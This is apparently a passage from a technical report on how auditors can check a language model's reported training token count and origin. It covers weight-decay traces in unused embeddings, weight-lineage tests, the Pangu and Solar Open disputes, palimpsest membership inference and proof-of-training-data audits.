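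The norms are more reliable for telling tokens the model has seen from those it has not. Thirteen byte values cannot occur in valid UTF-8 text, and in all four models their tokens had far lower norms than the byte tokens that encode parts of characters. An observer could use this contrast to look for an undeclared language, since tokens found only in that language should have low norms if the model never saw it.

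But these norms show only a token's share of the training text. Suppose a token makes up one in 100,000 tokens, so that it appears 150 million times in a 15-trillion-token run and 300 million times in a 30-trillion-token run. The observer calibrates the curve with other tokens from the same model, and their counts double too, so the estimate is one in 100,000 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to borrow Qwen3's total to turn shares into counts.

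Estimating a model's total training length requires a curve from another model with a known training length and nearly identical training settings. No such published curve exists for the four models, and the position of the fold differs even between the two Qwen models, which share a vocabulary.

### How weight decay could act as a clock

The input embedding rows of tokens that never appear in the training text may reveal more about the total length of training. Many developers use the AdamW optimizer with weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step and also contributes to forgetting. These rows receive no other updates, so they get slightly smaller with each step.

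The following derivation shows how an observer could turn that shrinkage into a token count. Let r₀ be the row's norm at the start, η_t the learning rate at step t and λ the weight-decay setting. After T steps the norm is

r_T = r₀ × (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

Because ηλ is very small, ln(1 − ηλ) is almost exactly −ηλ. Taking logarithms gives

ln(r₀ ÷ r_T) ≈ λ × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T) = λ × η_avg × T

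where η_avg is the average learning rate. If the developer processed B tokens per step, the total is

D = B × T ≈ B × ln(r₀ ÷ r_T) ÷ (λ × η_avg)

In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the same formula for the shrinking norm and test it on OLMoE, an open model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens. OLMoE has 251 input rows with norms below 10⁻⁶, and all but one of these norms are between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². None of the tokens for these rows appeared in a 364-million-token sample of the training data, while the row for every token that did appear had a norm of at least 0.11.

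That corresponds to ln(r₀ ÷ r_T) of about 26.3. The published training settings imply a value between 26 and 27, so the formula works well for this model.

From these figures, we estimate that training OLMoE on 20% more tokens at the same average learning rate and batch size would have made its unused rows about 190 times smaller. But assuming a starting norm twice as large as the real one would raise the estimated token count by only 2.6%.

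The observer may not know the average learning rate, but it cannot exceed the peak. The peak therefore gives a minimum number of steps:

T ≥ ln(r₀ ÷ r_T) ÷ (λ × η_peak)

For OLMoE, with λ = 0.1 and a peak of 4 × 10⁻⁴, this is about 660,000 steps. At 4 million tokens per step, for example, that would be at least 2.6 trillion tokens. Such a minimum could show that a reported token count is too low, provided the developer disclosed the other settings truthfully.

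### When the clock fails

The clock works only if the model has separate input and output embedding tables. Many smaller models use one table for both. Every row then takes part in predicting the next token, so even an unused token's row receives updates at every step. Liu and colleagues searched 291 repositories of open-weight models for tokens that the tokenizer can produce from ordinary text but whose rows have norms below 10⁻⁶. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables and in none of the 101 with a shared table.

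The method also works only if the developer applied weight decay to the input embedding. The Allen Institute for AI excluded it when training OLMo 2, so unused rows in that model should stay at their starting values. Rounding could also erase the effect if the developer keeps the weights in a 16-bit format during training, because a change of 0.004% per step can be too small to alter the stored values.

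Weight decay can shrink rows that a developer intends to leave unchanged. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) gives an example.

The developers were adding tokens for Indian languages to an NVIDIA model and tried to freeze the existing rows by setting their gradients to zero. Weight decay kept shrinking those rows anyway. The training loss looked normal, but English scores fell to near-random levels. The developers fixed the problem by restoring the old rows after every step.

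Even when unused rows shrink, the amount of shrinkage depends on the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, so it measures tokens only indirectly. In OLMoE, training on a trillion tokens at the average learning rate shrinks an unused row by a factor of about 170. At a tenth of that rate, the same number of tokens shrinks it by only 40%, and an observer who assumed the average rate would estimate 100 billion tokens instead of a trillion. Developers often finish training at a low learning rate, so this method would miss most of an unreported low-rate stage. Larger batches also lead to an undercount, because training on the same number of tokens then takes fewer steps.

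An unused row can also shrink too far to indicate training length. At OLMoE's rate, its entries would fall below the smallest number that standard 32-bit formats store at full precision after about 16 trillion tokens, and would become zero soon after. If the token appears even once, its row also receives an ordinary update, which is far larger than 10⁻¹², and the decay starts over.

A dishonest developer could easily replace this evidence with any values, because changing a row that no text can select doesn't affect the model's output. In MiniCPM5-2B, 478 unused rows are set exactly to zero, perhaps for innocent reasons, so they can't be used to estimate how long training lasted. The test is most useful when the developer didn't expect anyone to examine these rows.

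### Applying the clock to two Qwen models

The measurements by Zhang and colleagues let us try the derivation on models with undisclosed token counts. Dividing a row's norm by the square root of the model's width gives the typical size of one entry:

Qwen3.8-27B: 0.2277 ÷ √5120 = 0.0032

Qwen3.5-9B: 0.1992 ÷ √4096 = 0.0031

Both are about 0.003. The final weights fit two explanations. If Alibaba started the embedding entries at random values with a typical size of 0.02, as developers often do, weight decay has shrunk the unused rows about sixfold. If the entries started near 0.003, no decay has taken place.

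The spread of the norms also doesn't show whether weight decay has shrunk the rows. If the entries are independent random values from a normal distribution, the 99th percentile of the norms in Qwen3.8-27B should be about 2.3% above the median, and the measured 99th percentile, 0.233, is 2.3% above it. The rows therefore look like untouched random values, but weight decay would shrink them all by the same factor and leave their relative spread unchanged.

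The close match between the two models slightly favors a small starting value. If both had started at 0.02, their products of weight decay and summed learning rate would have to agree to within about 1%. This could happen if Alibaba used nearly the same schedule for both, but a shared starting value is a simpler explanation.

Even if the unused rows had shrunk sixfold, we could infer little about the token count. With OLMoE's weight decay and peak learning rate, that much shrinkage would take at least 46,000 steps, or about 0.18 trillion tokens at 4 million per step. This minimum is far too low to test a count in the tens of trillions. OLMoE's settings would also be a poor match for a long Qwen run, because training on 36 trillion tokens with them would have shrunk the unused rows to zero.

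If Alibaba released an earlier checkpoint, such as one from the middle of the Qwen3.8-27B run, dividing an unused row's norm in that checkpoint by the same row's norm in the final model would cancel the starting value. A ratio of exactly 1 would suggest that weight decay was off, and a larger ratio would measure how much the row decayed between the two points.

### Why the size of other weights is a poor guide

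An observer could try measuring the weights that the model does use instead of unused rows. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) reported that the overall weight norm of Google's T5 model grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. If every model followed this rule, a norm twice as large would imply four times as many steps.

Weight decay eventually stops the growth of weight norms. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), a detailed record of one training run, the norms of some attention weights stopped growing after about 120 to 180 billion tokens. A test based on those norms could not distinguish training on 1 trillion tokens from training on 10 trillion.

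Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, explain where the weights settle. Random updates push them apart while weight decay pulls them toward zero. When the two effects balance, the typical size of a weight is

b = √(η ÷ 2λ)

The formula contains the learning rate η and the weight decay λ but not the number of tokens. The weights approach this balance over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 4 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, that is 25,000 steps, a small part of a modern run. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the main weight matrices were already at 80 to 98% of the predicted size between 70,000 and 300,000 steps.

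The input embedding in OLMo 2 behaves differently because it has no weight decay. Its typical entry grew from 0.020 at the start to 0.102 after 100,000 steps and 0.153 after 300,000. Nakatsuka and Kubo model this as a random walk:

(entry size)² = (starting size)² + c² × (η₁² + η₂² + … + η_T²)

The constant c describes how strongly successive updates add up. An observer can estimate c from one checkpoint and use it to estimate how many steps another was trained for. If we estimate c from the checkpoint at 100,000 steps and assume a constant learning rate, the formula gives about 230,000 steps for the later checkpoint instead of the actual 300,000. The estimate is low mainly because c fell as training continued.

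This method is accurate enough to detect a run several times longer than reported, but it requires an earlier checkpoint with a trustworthy step count. It also barely detects late training, when the learning rate is low. The formula squares the learning rate, so a step at a tenth of the peak rate adds only a hundredth as much as a step at the peak.

### Recovering data proportions from weights

Researchers have also tried to infer the mixture of training data from weights. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, and creates 15 artificial checkpoints by blending their weights in different proportions. At each checkpoint, it tests how strongly examples from each category of data would push the model toward the fine-tuned version. A small neural network then uses these measurements to estimate each category's share of the training data.

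The researchers tested WARP by fine-tuning BERT and GPT-2, two small older models, on known mixtures of four text datasets. WARP's average error per category was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares gave an error of 15.4 points for both, so WARP reduced the error by about 70% for BERT but only about a third for GPT-2.

The method needs the base model and labeled examples from every category, and Huang and colleagues have not yet tested it on large models. It covers only fine-tuning data, so it cannot recover the data mixture used to train a model from random weights.

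WARP also outputs only shares of the training mixture, which add up to 100% however many tokens the model processed. In one GPT-2 experiment, the researchers applied it to models fine-tuned for 9, 12 and 18 passes through the same amount of data. Its average error in recovering the mixture was similar for all three, at 13.0, 14.7 and 12.4 percentage points.

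## Testing for an undeclared starting model

Suppose a developer reports training a model from random weights on 5 trillion tokens, but started from a model that had already processed 18 trillion. The finished model has learned from 23 trillion tokens, 4.6 times the reported count. The developer's hardware records would match the 5 trillion, so an observer has to identify the earlier model to detect the other 18 trillion.

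Public labels are unreliable evidence of which model a developer started from. Hugging Face lets developers name that model, but the field is optional and the site doesn't verify it, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing models' origins. The observer can instead compare the model's weights with those of possible starting models. This requires both sets of weights, so it can't identify a starting model that its developer never released.

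### Independence tests

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into a statistical test with a known false-positive rate. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights, which can be true even if they share an architecture and training data.

The test compares the two models' feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each layer has thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, because shuffling them together with their weights doesn't change the model's output. If the two models started from independent random weights, unit 1 in one model should be no more similar to unit 1 in the other than to unit 5,000. In a fine-tuned copy, each unit usually stays most similar to the unit in the same position in the original.

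The observer proceeds as follows:

1. Take the same weight matrix from the same layer of both models.
2. Pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible.
3. Calculate the rank correlation r between the positions of the paired units. It is 1 if every unit's partner has the same position.
4. Convert r to a p-value, and combine the p-values from all layers.

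For h hidden units, the conversion uses

t = r × √((h − 2) ÷ (1 − r²)).

With 10,000 units, a correlation of only 0.05 gives t = 5.0, which would occur by chance about 3 times in 10 million. This version needs no text or queries.

The false-positive rate is exact if at least one of the two developers used a training method that treats all hidden units alike, as the usual methods do. The observer therefore doesn't have to trust the accused developer's account of its training.

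Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. The test detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 3 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. When they compared Llama 2 7B with four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's 2 trillion, an increase of 37.5%. The test would probably still work in the opening example, but the Llemma result doesn't prove it. The 5 trillion new tokens in that example are only 28% of the starting model's 18 trillion, but they are more than six times as many as Llemma's.

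They also checked whether similar training alone could cause a false positive. They trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, with different random starting weights and data orders. After 18 billion tokens, the p-value was 0.82.

A dishonest developer could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after training, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version for layers where each unit has a row of weights in each of two matrices. Anyone who shuffles one matrix has to shuffle the other in the same way. The observer runs sample text through both models, uses each matrix separately to pair the units of one model with those of the other, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

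The second version also works on models with different sizes and architectures. It still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced a feed-forward layer in a Llama 2 derivative with one they had trained from random weights to imitate the original. Its results are not exact p-values, though. On the 141 unrelated pairs, they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, but 141 pairs are too few to confirm an error rate of one in a million.

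A positive result shows that the two models share an origin, but not which came first. Both may descend from a third model and share only that model's training tokens. The developer may also have started from an intermediate checkpoint or copied only some layers. For example, Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the second version of the test identified which layers Meta had kept. Before adding all 18 trillion tokens to the count, the observer needs evidence that the developer started from the final weights.

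### Layer statistics and the Pangu dispute

The 2025 accusation against Huawei was based on a simpler comparison. On July 4, HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had made Pangu Pro MoE by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares two models using the four main weight matrices in each attention layer, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. For each matrix, the method calculates the standard deviation of the weights in every layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. It then rescales each curve to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and correlates it with the corresponding curve from the other model.

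For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, while pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The curves also stayed similar in known cases of derivation, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from its Qwen-1.8B. Yoon and colleagues also found similar curves in the feed-forward layers of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B.

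The comparison does not establish an error rate. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, so even if no unrelated pair reached 0.927, the false-positive rate could still be a few percent. Correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 also suggest that these curves tend to resemble each other regardless of the models' origins. The most useful control would have been a pair like the two OLMo models, trained in the same way from different random weights, but the paper doesn't include one.

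*Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares several methods and finds that one, called PDF, gives high scores even to models with independent origins. PDF is probably the HonestAGI method, which Yoon and colleagues call "parameter distribution fingerprinting". If so, a high correlation is much weaker evidence of shared origin than it first appeared.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5 and called Pangu the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Zhang (2025) reports that the accusers also found a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei acknowledged following common open-source practices in some of its code and said it had correctly licensed and marked all such components, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes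 back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The notice is evidence of shared code, which a developer can use without copying any weights.

The dispute was never clearly resolved, and *modelDNA* reports that no neutral party was able to redo the calculations. Whether Huawei started from a Qwen2.5 model makes a large difference to the token count. Yoon and colleagues give Huawei's reported count as 13 trillion in one place and 15 trillion in another. If Huawei trained on 13 trillion tokens after starting from a Qwen2.5 model trained on 18 trillion, the total would be 31 trillion.

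### The Solar Open dispute

The accusation against Upstage in January 2026 used the LayerNorm parameters and a different statistic, cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers a and b, it is

cosine = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. A value of 1 means that the lists are proportional. Ko reported 96.8% for parts of Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air.

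That number is unremarkable for LayerNorm parameters, which are mostly positive and close to their average. If two unrelated lists have the same mean m and standard deviation s, their expected cosine similarity is about

m² ÷ (m² + s²).

When s is 18% of m, this gives 0.97, almost exactly the figure that Ko presented as evidence of copying.

Ko's own company, Sionic AI, later reached the same conclusion. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeated the comparison after subtracting each list's mean, which turns cosine similarity into ordinary correlation. It also added two controls: INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

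| Models compared | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tuned from GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar Open has a lower cosine similarity to GLM than Phi does. Solar Open's layers were also nearly as similar to other GLM layers (0.940 on average) as to the corresponding ones (0.950). Sionic AI confirmed that fine-tuning had changed some of INTELLECT-3's LayerNorm values, so the model's correlation of 1.00 was not simply due to those parameters being unchanged.

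The correlation of 0.01 removes the evidence for copying, but it doesn't prove that Upstage trained the model independently. A developer could copy a model and still bring the correlation close to zero by reordering its internal channels. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm parameters alone cannot establish a model's origin.

Upstage had made the same objection to the statistic on January 2. Its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, added that the disputed parameters were only about 0.0004% of the model, Digital Today reported. Kim also said that models in the same family usually share more than 70% of their tokenizer entries, whereas Solar Open shares about 80,000 of its 196,000 entries, or 41%, with the other model. The tokenizer comparison is weaker evidence, because a developer can replace a model's tokenizer and keep most of its weights. Upstage's training logs and checkpoints were more direct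 evidence.

After Ko's apology, Upstage advanced to the next round of South Korea's national AI competition, according to Venture Square. 吳 (2026) reports in *Upstage AI模型Solar Open效率超越巨頭 規劃擴大參數並整合VLM功能* that Solar Open was trained on 20 trillion tokens. If Solar Open had started from GLM-4.5-Air, as alleged, and GLM-4.5-Air had been trained on the same 23 trillion tokens as the full GLM-4.5, the total would have been about 43 trillion.

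*modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst error a lineage tool can make. It therefore uses conservative thresholds, can return no verdict in unclear cases, and prints typical scores for unrelated models beside each result. A comparison with Phi's 99%, for example, would have made Ko's 96.8% much less convincing.

### A confirmed case in the same competition

Another entrant, Naver Cloud, had used part of an existing model in its HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think. The part was the vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can use. Newsspace (2026) reports that the encoder's weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a correlation of at least 98.98% with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen series. The high correlation distinguishes this case from Solar Open's.

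Naver did not dispute the borrowing. A representative called the encoder a compatible tool that the company could replace with its own, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. On January 15, the science ministry disqualified Naver for failing the originality requirement. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) explains that entrants had to train their models end to end from scratch. In June, Naver announced its own encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

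A borrowed encoder matters less for a token count than a borrowed language model. The encoder brings in earlier training on images, but the text token count for the rest of the model can still be correct. The Rio 3.5 Open case in June 2026 is more relevant here because the borrowed weights were part of the language model.

### The palimpsest method

If a developer offers a model only through a service, an outsider can't compare its weights with another model's. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a way to test the model's origin by querying it. Their test relies on the fact that language models tend to remember text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier, and that a model's derivatives inherit this pattern.

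The observer needs the suspected starting model's training data in its original order:

1. Choose short passages at random from that data and record when each appeared.
2. Measure the log probability that the tested model gives each passage.
3. Subtract the log probability from an unrelated reference model, to adjust for some passages being easier to predict.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the result and the passages' positions in training.

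The null hypothesis is that the tested model is independent of the suspected starting model's training run. If the data for that run was shuffled randomly, an independent model should show no correlation with the order of the training data, and the test's false-positive rate is exact. The observer should use passages from a single shuffled stage, because developers often put their best text at the end of training.

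The correlations are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test can require a lot of text. To expect a p-value of 10⁻⁸, the observer needs about (5.6 ÷ r)² passages, where r is the correlation. At 64 tokens per passage, that is about 200,000 tokens for a correlation of 0.1 and about 20 million for a correlation of 0.01.

| Tested models | Further training | Query tokens | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
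| 29 Pythia derivatives | Fine-tuning | 100,000 | At most 10⁻⁸ for all but four |
| 12 OLMo derivatives | Fine-tuning | 5 million | Below 10⁻⁴ for all |
| OLMo 7B | 544 billion tokens | 64 million | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| OLMo-1.7 7B | 2.3 trillion tokens | 256 million | Below 10⁻⁴ |

For the last two rows, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the final model against the data order from the first pass, so the further training was ordinary pretraining. The signal was still detectable after 2.3 trillion tokens, about three times as many as in the Llemma comparison. Testing after the 5 trillion tokens in the opening example would probably require even more queries.

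The four Pythia derivatives with weaker results each had only 1.4 billion parameters. The fine-tuning that hid their origin also made three of them much worse at predicting ordinary text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 nats compared with about 3 for their starting models.

Token probabilities make the test easier but aren't essential. The observer can estimate them roughly from the model's responses, and Kuditipudi and colleagues still obtained low p-values with one response per prediction.

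The need for ordered training data is a much greater obstacle. Alibaba could use this method to test whether Pangu descended from Qwen2.5, but outsiders could not, because they don't have its training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of just one part of their training data, such as Wikipedia pages, so that others can check the result.

The method can also expose mistakes in a model's documentation. Pythia-2.8b-deduped was supposed to be trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its responses matched the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

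### Distillation

In distillation, a student model may learn its teacher's phrasing, knowledge and mistakes without inheriting any of the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent if it started from its own random weights, so their tests should not flag it.

Some distilled models also inherit weights. The independence test gave a value of about 10⁻⁶³ for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from it, probably because DistilGPT2's developers also used some of GPT-2's layers as a starting point.

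Similar answers are poor evidence of distillation because models trained on similar text also answer alike. When Zhu and colleagues compared next-token predictions, the independently trained Amber was closer to Llama 2 7B than CodeLlama was, even though Meta had made CodeLlama from Llama 2. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that independent models can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. An observer who relied on similar outputs could therefore accuse an innocent developer or miss a real case.

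The teacher's developer can make detection more likely by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the words the model generates. Student models can learn to reproduce the pattern, but Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it doesn't reliably survive further fine-tuning. A dishonest developer might therefore remove it with ordinary post-training, even without knowing it was there.

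If the student's developer publishes its synthetic training text, an observer can test that text directly. One version of the palimpsest method counts how often eight-token sequences in the text match passages from different points in the teacher's training. In an experiment with Pythia 6.9B, the median p-value was 0.025 with 1.3 million tokens and 0.0003 with 19 million. A second version compares the teacher with copies whose last stage of training used a different data order. With OLMo 2 7B, the median p-value was 0.0014 with only 640 tokens, though the results varied widely. Both versions need the teacher's training data, which the developers of most commercial models keep secret.

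Distillation also complicates the palimpsest test for an undeclared starting model. If a teacher model's text carries traces of the order in which the teacher saw its training data, a student trained on enough of that text might pick them up. The experiments tested only derivatives that had inherited weights, so it is unclear how strong this effect would be. So a positive result from queries alone may not rule out distillation.

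The teacher's training tokens do not belong in the student's count. Suppose a teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens writes 500 billion tokens of examples, and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter student on those plus 5 trillion tokens of web text. The student's count is 5.5 trillion, so a developer that reports 5 trillion has left out the teacher's examples. Adding the teacher's 15 trillion to the 5.5 trillion would put the student's training compute at 9.8 × 10²³ operations instead of the correct 2.6 × 10²³.

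A model can have both a starting model and a teacher. The full count of training tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, discussed earlier, includes the tokens used to train its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the answers from its teacher, R1, but not the tokens used to train R1.

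## What the developer's records could prove

Someone who has only a finished model must infer the length of training from its effects. If the developer opens its records, an auditor can count the tokens in the declared training data and then check whether that data produced the released weights. The auditor must establish that the developer trained on everything it declared and on nothing else. Ruling out additional data is much harder than confirming that the declared data was used, but it is necessary for detecting an understated token count.

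### The training transcript

Choi and colleagues use the name Proof-of-Training-Data for any procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor of which data produced a model. In their version, the developer hands over a transcript containing the training data in the order used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which divide the run into segments.

The auditor could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much compute as all AI developers combined. Instead, the auditor retrains a sample of segments. For each one, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint:

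reproduction error = distance between the retrained and reported checkpoints ÷ average distance of the two from the starting checkpoint

The distance between two checkpoints is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. The distance between the auditor's rerun and the developer's checkpoint is rarely zero, because small differences in rounding make reruns diverge even when the records are accurate. The auditor repeats some segments to measure how much distance rounding causes, and investigates any segment well above that.

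The transcript must also be the only one that fits the model. Otherwise, a developer could construct a false record, with different data, that leads to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed for training from the data:

seed = hash(hash of item 1, hash of item 2, …, hash of last item, number chosen by the developer)

A hash is a short code that changes unpredictably if any part of the input changes. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later alters a single character in one document, the seed changes, so the starting weights and data order also change and the checkpoints no longer match. The chosen number lets the developer run several experiments on the same data.

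Fixing the starting weights also guards against an undeclared starting model, because borrowed weights would not match those the seed generates. But the developer has to adopt this seed before training, so an auditor can't apply the safeguard to an existing model. For later stages such as mid-training, the developer can derive a new seed from each new dataset. The safeguard does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training.

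### The memorization test

Retraining is expensive, so the auditor needs a cheaper test that can cover every segment. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly becomes better at predicting text it has just seen. For an item d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorization(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

The held-out text is the items that the seed places last in the order, which the developer leaves out of training. If the average loss on this text is 3.10 nats and the loss on d is 3.04 nats, the memorization of d is 0.06 nats. Individual items vary widely, so the auditor averages over many.

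Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, memorization of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after it and then faded. The peaks were only a few hundredths of a nat. They found the same pattern in Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. It also appeared when GPT-2 went through its data twice, but disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with the wrong data order.

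The pattern was clearer in larger models. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, it was visible near the end of training even with 0.1% of the data. In the 70-million-parameter version, it had become faint by then, probably because the learning rate was low. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, caution that models may not always overfit temporarily in this way.

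To check the data order, the auditor measures how much the memorization of each sampled item rose during its segment. If the declared order were false, about half the items would show a rise above the median for the training data as a whole. If 600 of 1,000 items exceed that median, the probability of a result at least that high by chance is less than one in a billion.

The cost of 1.3% of training compute mentioned earlier assumes a 1% sample. The auditor calculates the loss on four samples per checkpoint, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text:

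4 × 1% × ⅓ = 1.3%

For Llama 3.1 8B, which took 1.46 million H100-hours to train, that would be about 19,000 hours, or $39,000 at $2 per hour. Retraining 1% of the segments would add roughly another 1% of the original training compute.

### Why added data is harder to find than missing data

If a developer claims to have trained on data that it actually skipped, the auditor has that data and can test it. Skipped items behave like held-out text, so their memorization doesn't jump. Choi and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the share that the developer skipped:

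limit = share of declared items with a jump in the lowest tenth of held-out jumps ÷ 10%

If 2% of a segment's declared items have jumps that low, the developer skipped at most about 20% of the segment. In the GPT-2 experiments, this upper limit distinguished complete segments from ones in which the researchers had skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. It was too loose to be useful for the smallest Pythia model.

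The memorization test cannot detect unreported data, because the auditor doesn't have the text and can't measure the loss on it. The declared items look normal because the developer did train on them. Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one GPT-2 segment, and the test showed no difference.

However, extra training moves the weights further. The distance between checkpoints spiked in the GPT-2 segments with 50% more web text. It also spiked in those with only 5% more data when the addition was computer code, which differed from the declared text. Retraining those segments on the declared data alone gave weights noticeably different from the reported ones. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, retraining revealed extra data equal to 1/32 of one of the 143 segments, or about 0.02% of the whole run.

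| Check | Declared data skipped | Undeclared data in one segment | Undeclared data throughout the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization test | Flags the segment | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Distance between checkpoints | May be unusually small | Often spikes | No spike, because every segment is longer |
| Retraining | Confirms it | Detects it if the auditor picks that segment | Can detect it in any segment |

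If a developer spreads the extra data throughout the run, no segment stands out, so the auditor also has to retrain some chosen at random. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the chance that k random checks include at least one false record, when a fraction p of the records are false:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

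Suppose a developer reports training on 15 trillion tokens, in 1,000 segments of 15 billion each, but used 18 trillion. If it doubled the data in 200 segments, retraining 20 random segments would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and would take about 2% of the original run's compute. If it instead put all 3 trillion extra tokens into 10 segments, the chance would fall to 18%, but each of those segments would contain 21 times the declared data, so the distance between checkpoints should make them conspicuous.

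Small omissions can escape both checks. If the developer added 10% more data to each of 10 segments, 20 random retrainings would have only an 18% chance of including one of them, and even then the distances might look ordinary. The added data would total 15 billion tokens, just 0.1% of the reported count, but the earlier code-edit example shows that 10 billion well-chosen tokens can greatly improve a particular skill.

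A developer might try to hide added data by removing the same amount of declared data, which keeps the weights from moving unusually far. The reported count would be correct, but the description of the data would be false. Choi and colleagues point out that the memorization test can catch the removal. They also acknowledge that a developer might disguise extra training by misreporting other settings, and they leave defenses against this to future work.

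The auditor also needs access to confidential data, weights and code, as well as hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run. Choi and colleagues call their tests an "opening proposal" because the tests defeat the known attacks but are not guaranteed to defeat new ones.

### Fully open runs

Some developers publish most of this transcript. According to *OPEN-1B*, the developers of OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia release the training data and recipe along with the weights. Pythia's developers also published 144 checkpoints and the exact data order, so Choi and colleagues could test Pythia's records without the developers' help. The public data order also revealed the Pythia labeling mistake described earlier.

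An outsider can count the tokens in such a run, follow the loss from checkpoint to checkpoint and retrain any segment, which for Pythia is about 0.7% of the run. But publishing 6 trillion tokens does not prove that a developer trained on only those tokens. Outsiders still have to look for additions by retraining, and reruns on the same data differ slightly, so a very small addition can look like hardware noise.

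### Reproducing training exactly

The noise comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Different chips divide the work differently, and the small discrepancies grow over many training steps. If auditors could eliminate these discrepancies, even one extra token should produce a visible mismatch.

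Srivastava and colleagues had the developer train at higher precision, round the intermediate results and record the direction of rounding where another chip might round differently. An auditor who repeats the training with this record gets identical weights. This worked across three types of NVIDIA chip, both for fully training ResNet-50 (an image model with 23 million parameters) and for fine-tuning GPT-2. If the auditor's weights differ from the developer's, they can find the first step where they disagree by comparing hashes of their checkpoints, halving the search range each time. This would take about 15 comparisons for a run of 18,000 steps.

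*Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplication exactly on ordinary processors. The auditor has to know which chip the developer used but doesn't need to own one, and the developer doesn't have to change its software. In tests on large matrices, the results always matched. Ordinary processors are much slower than AI chips, so the method is more practical for checking individual operations or steps than for repeating long segments.

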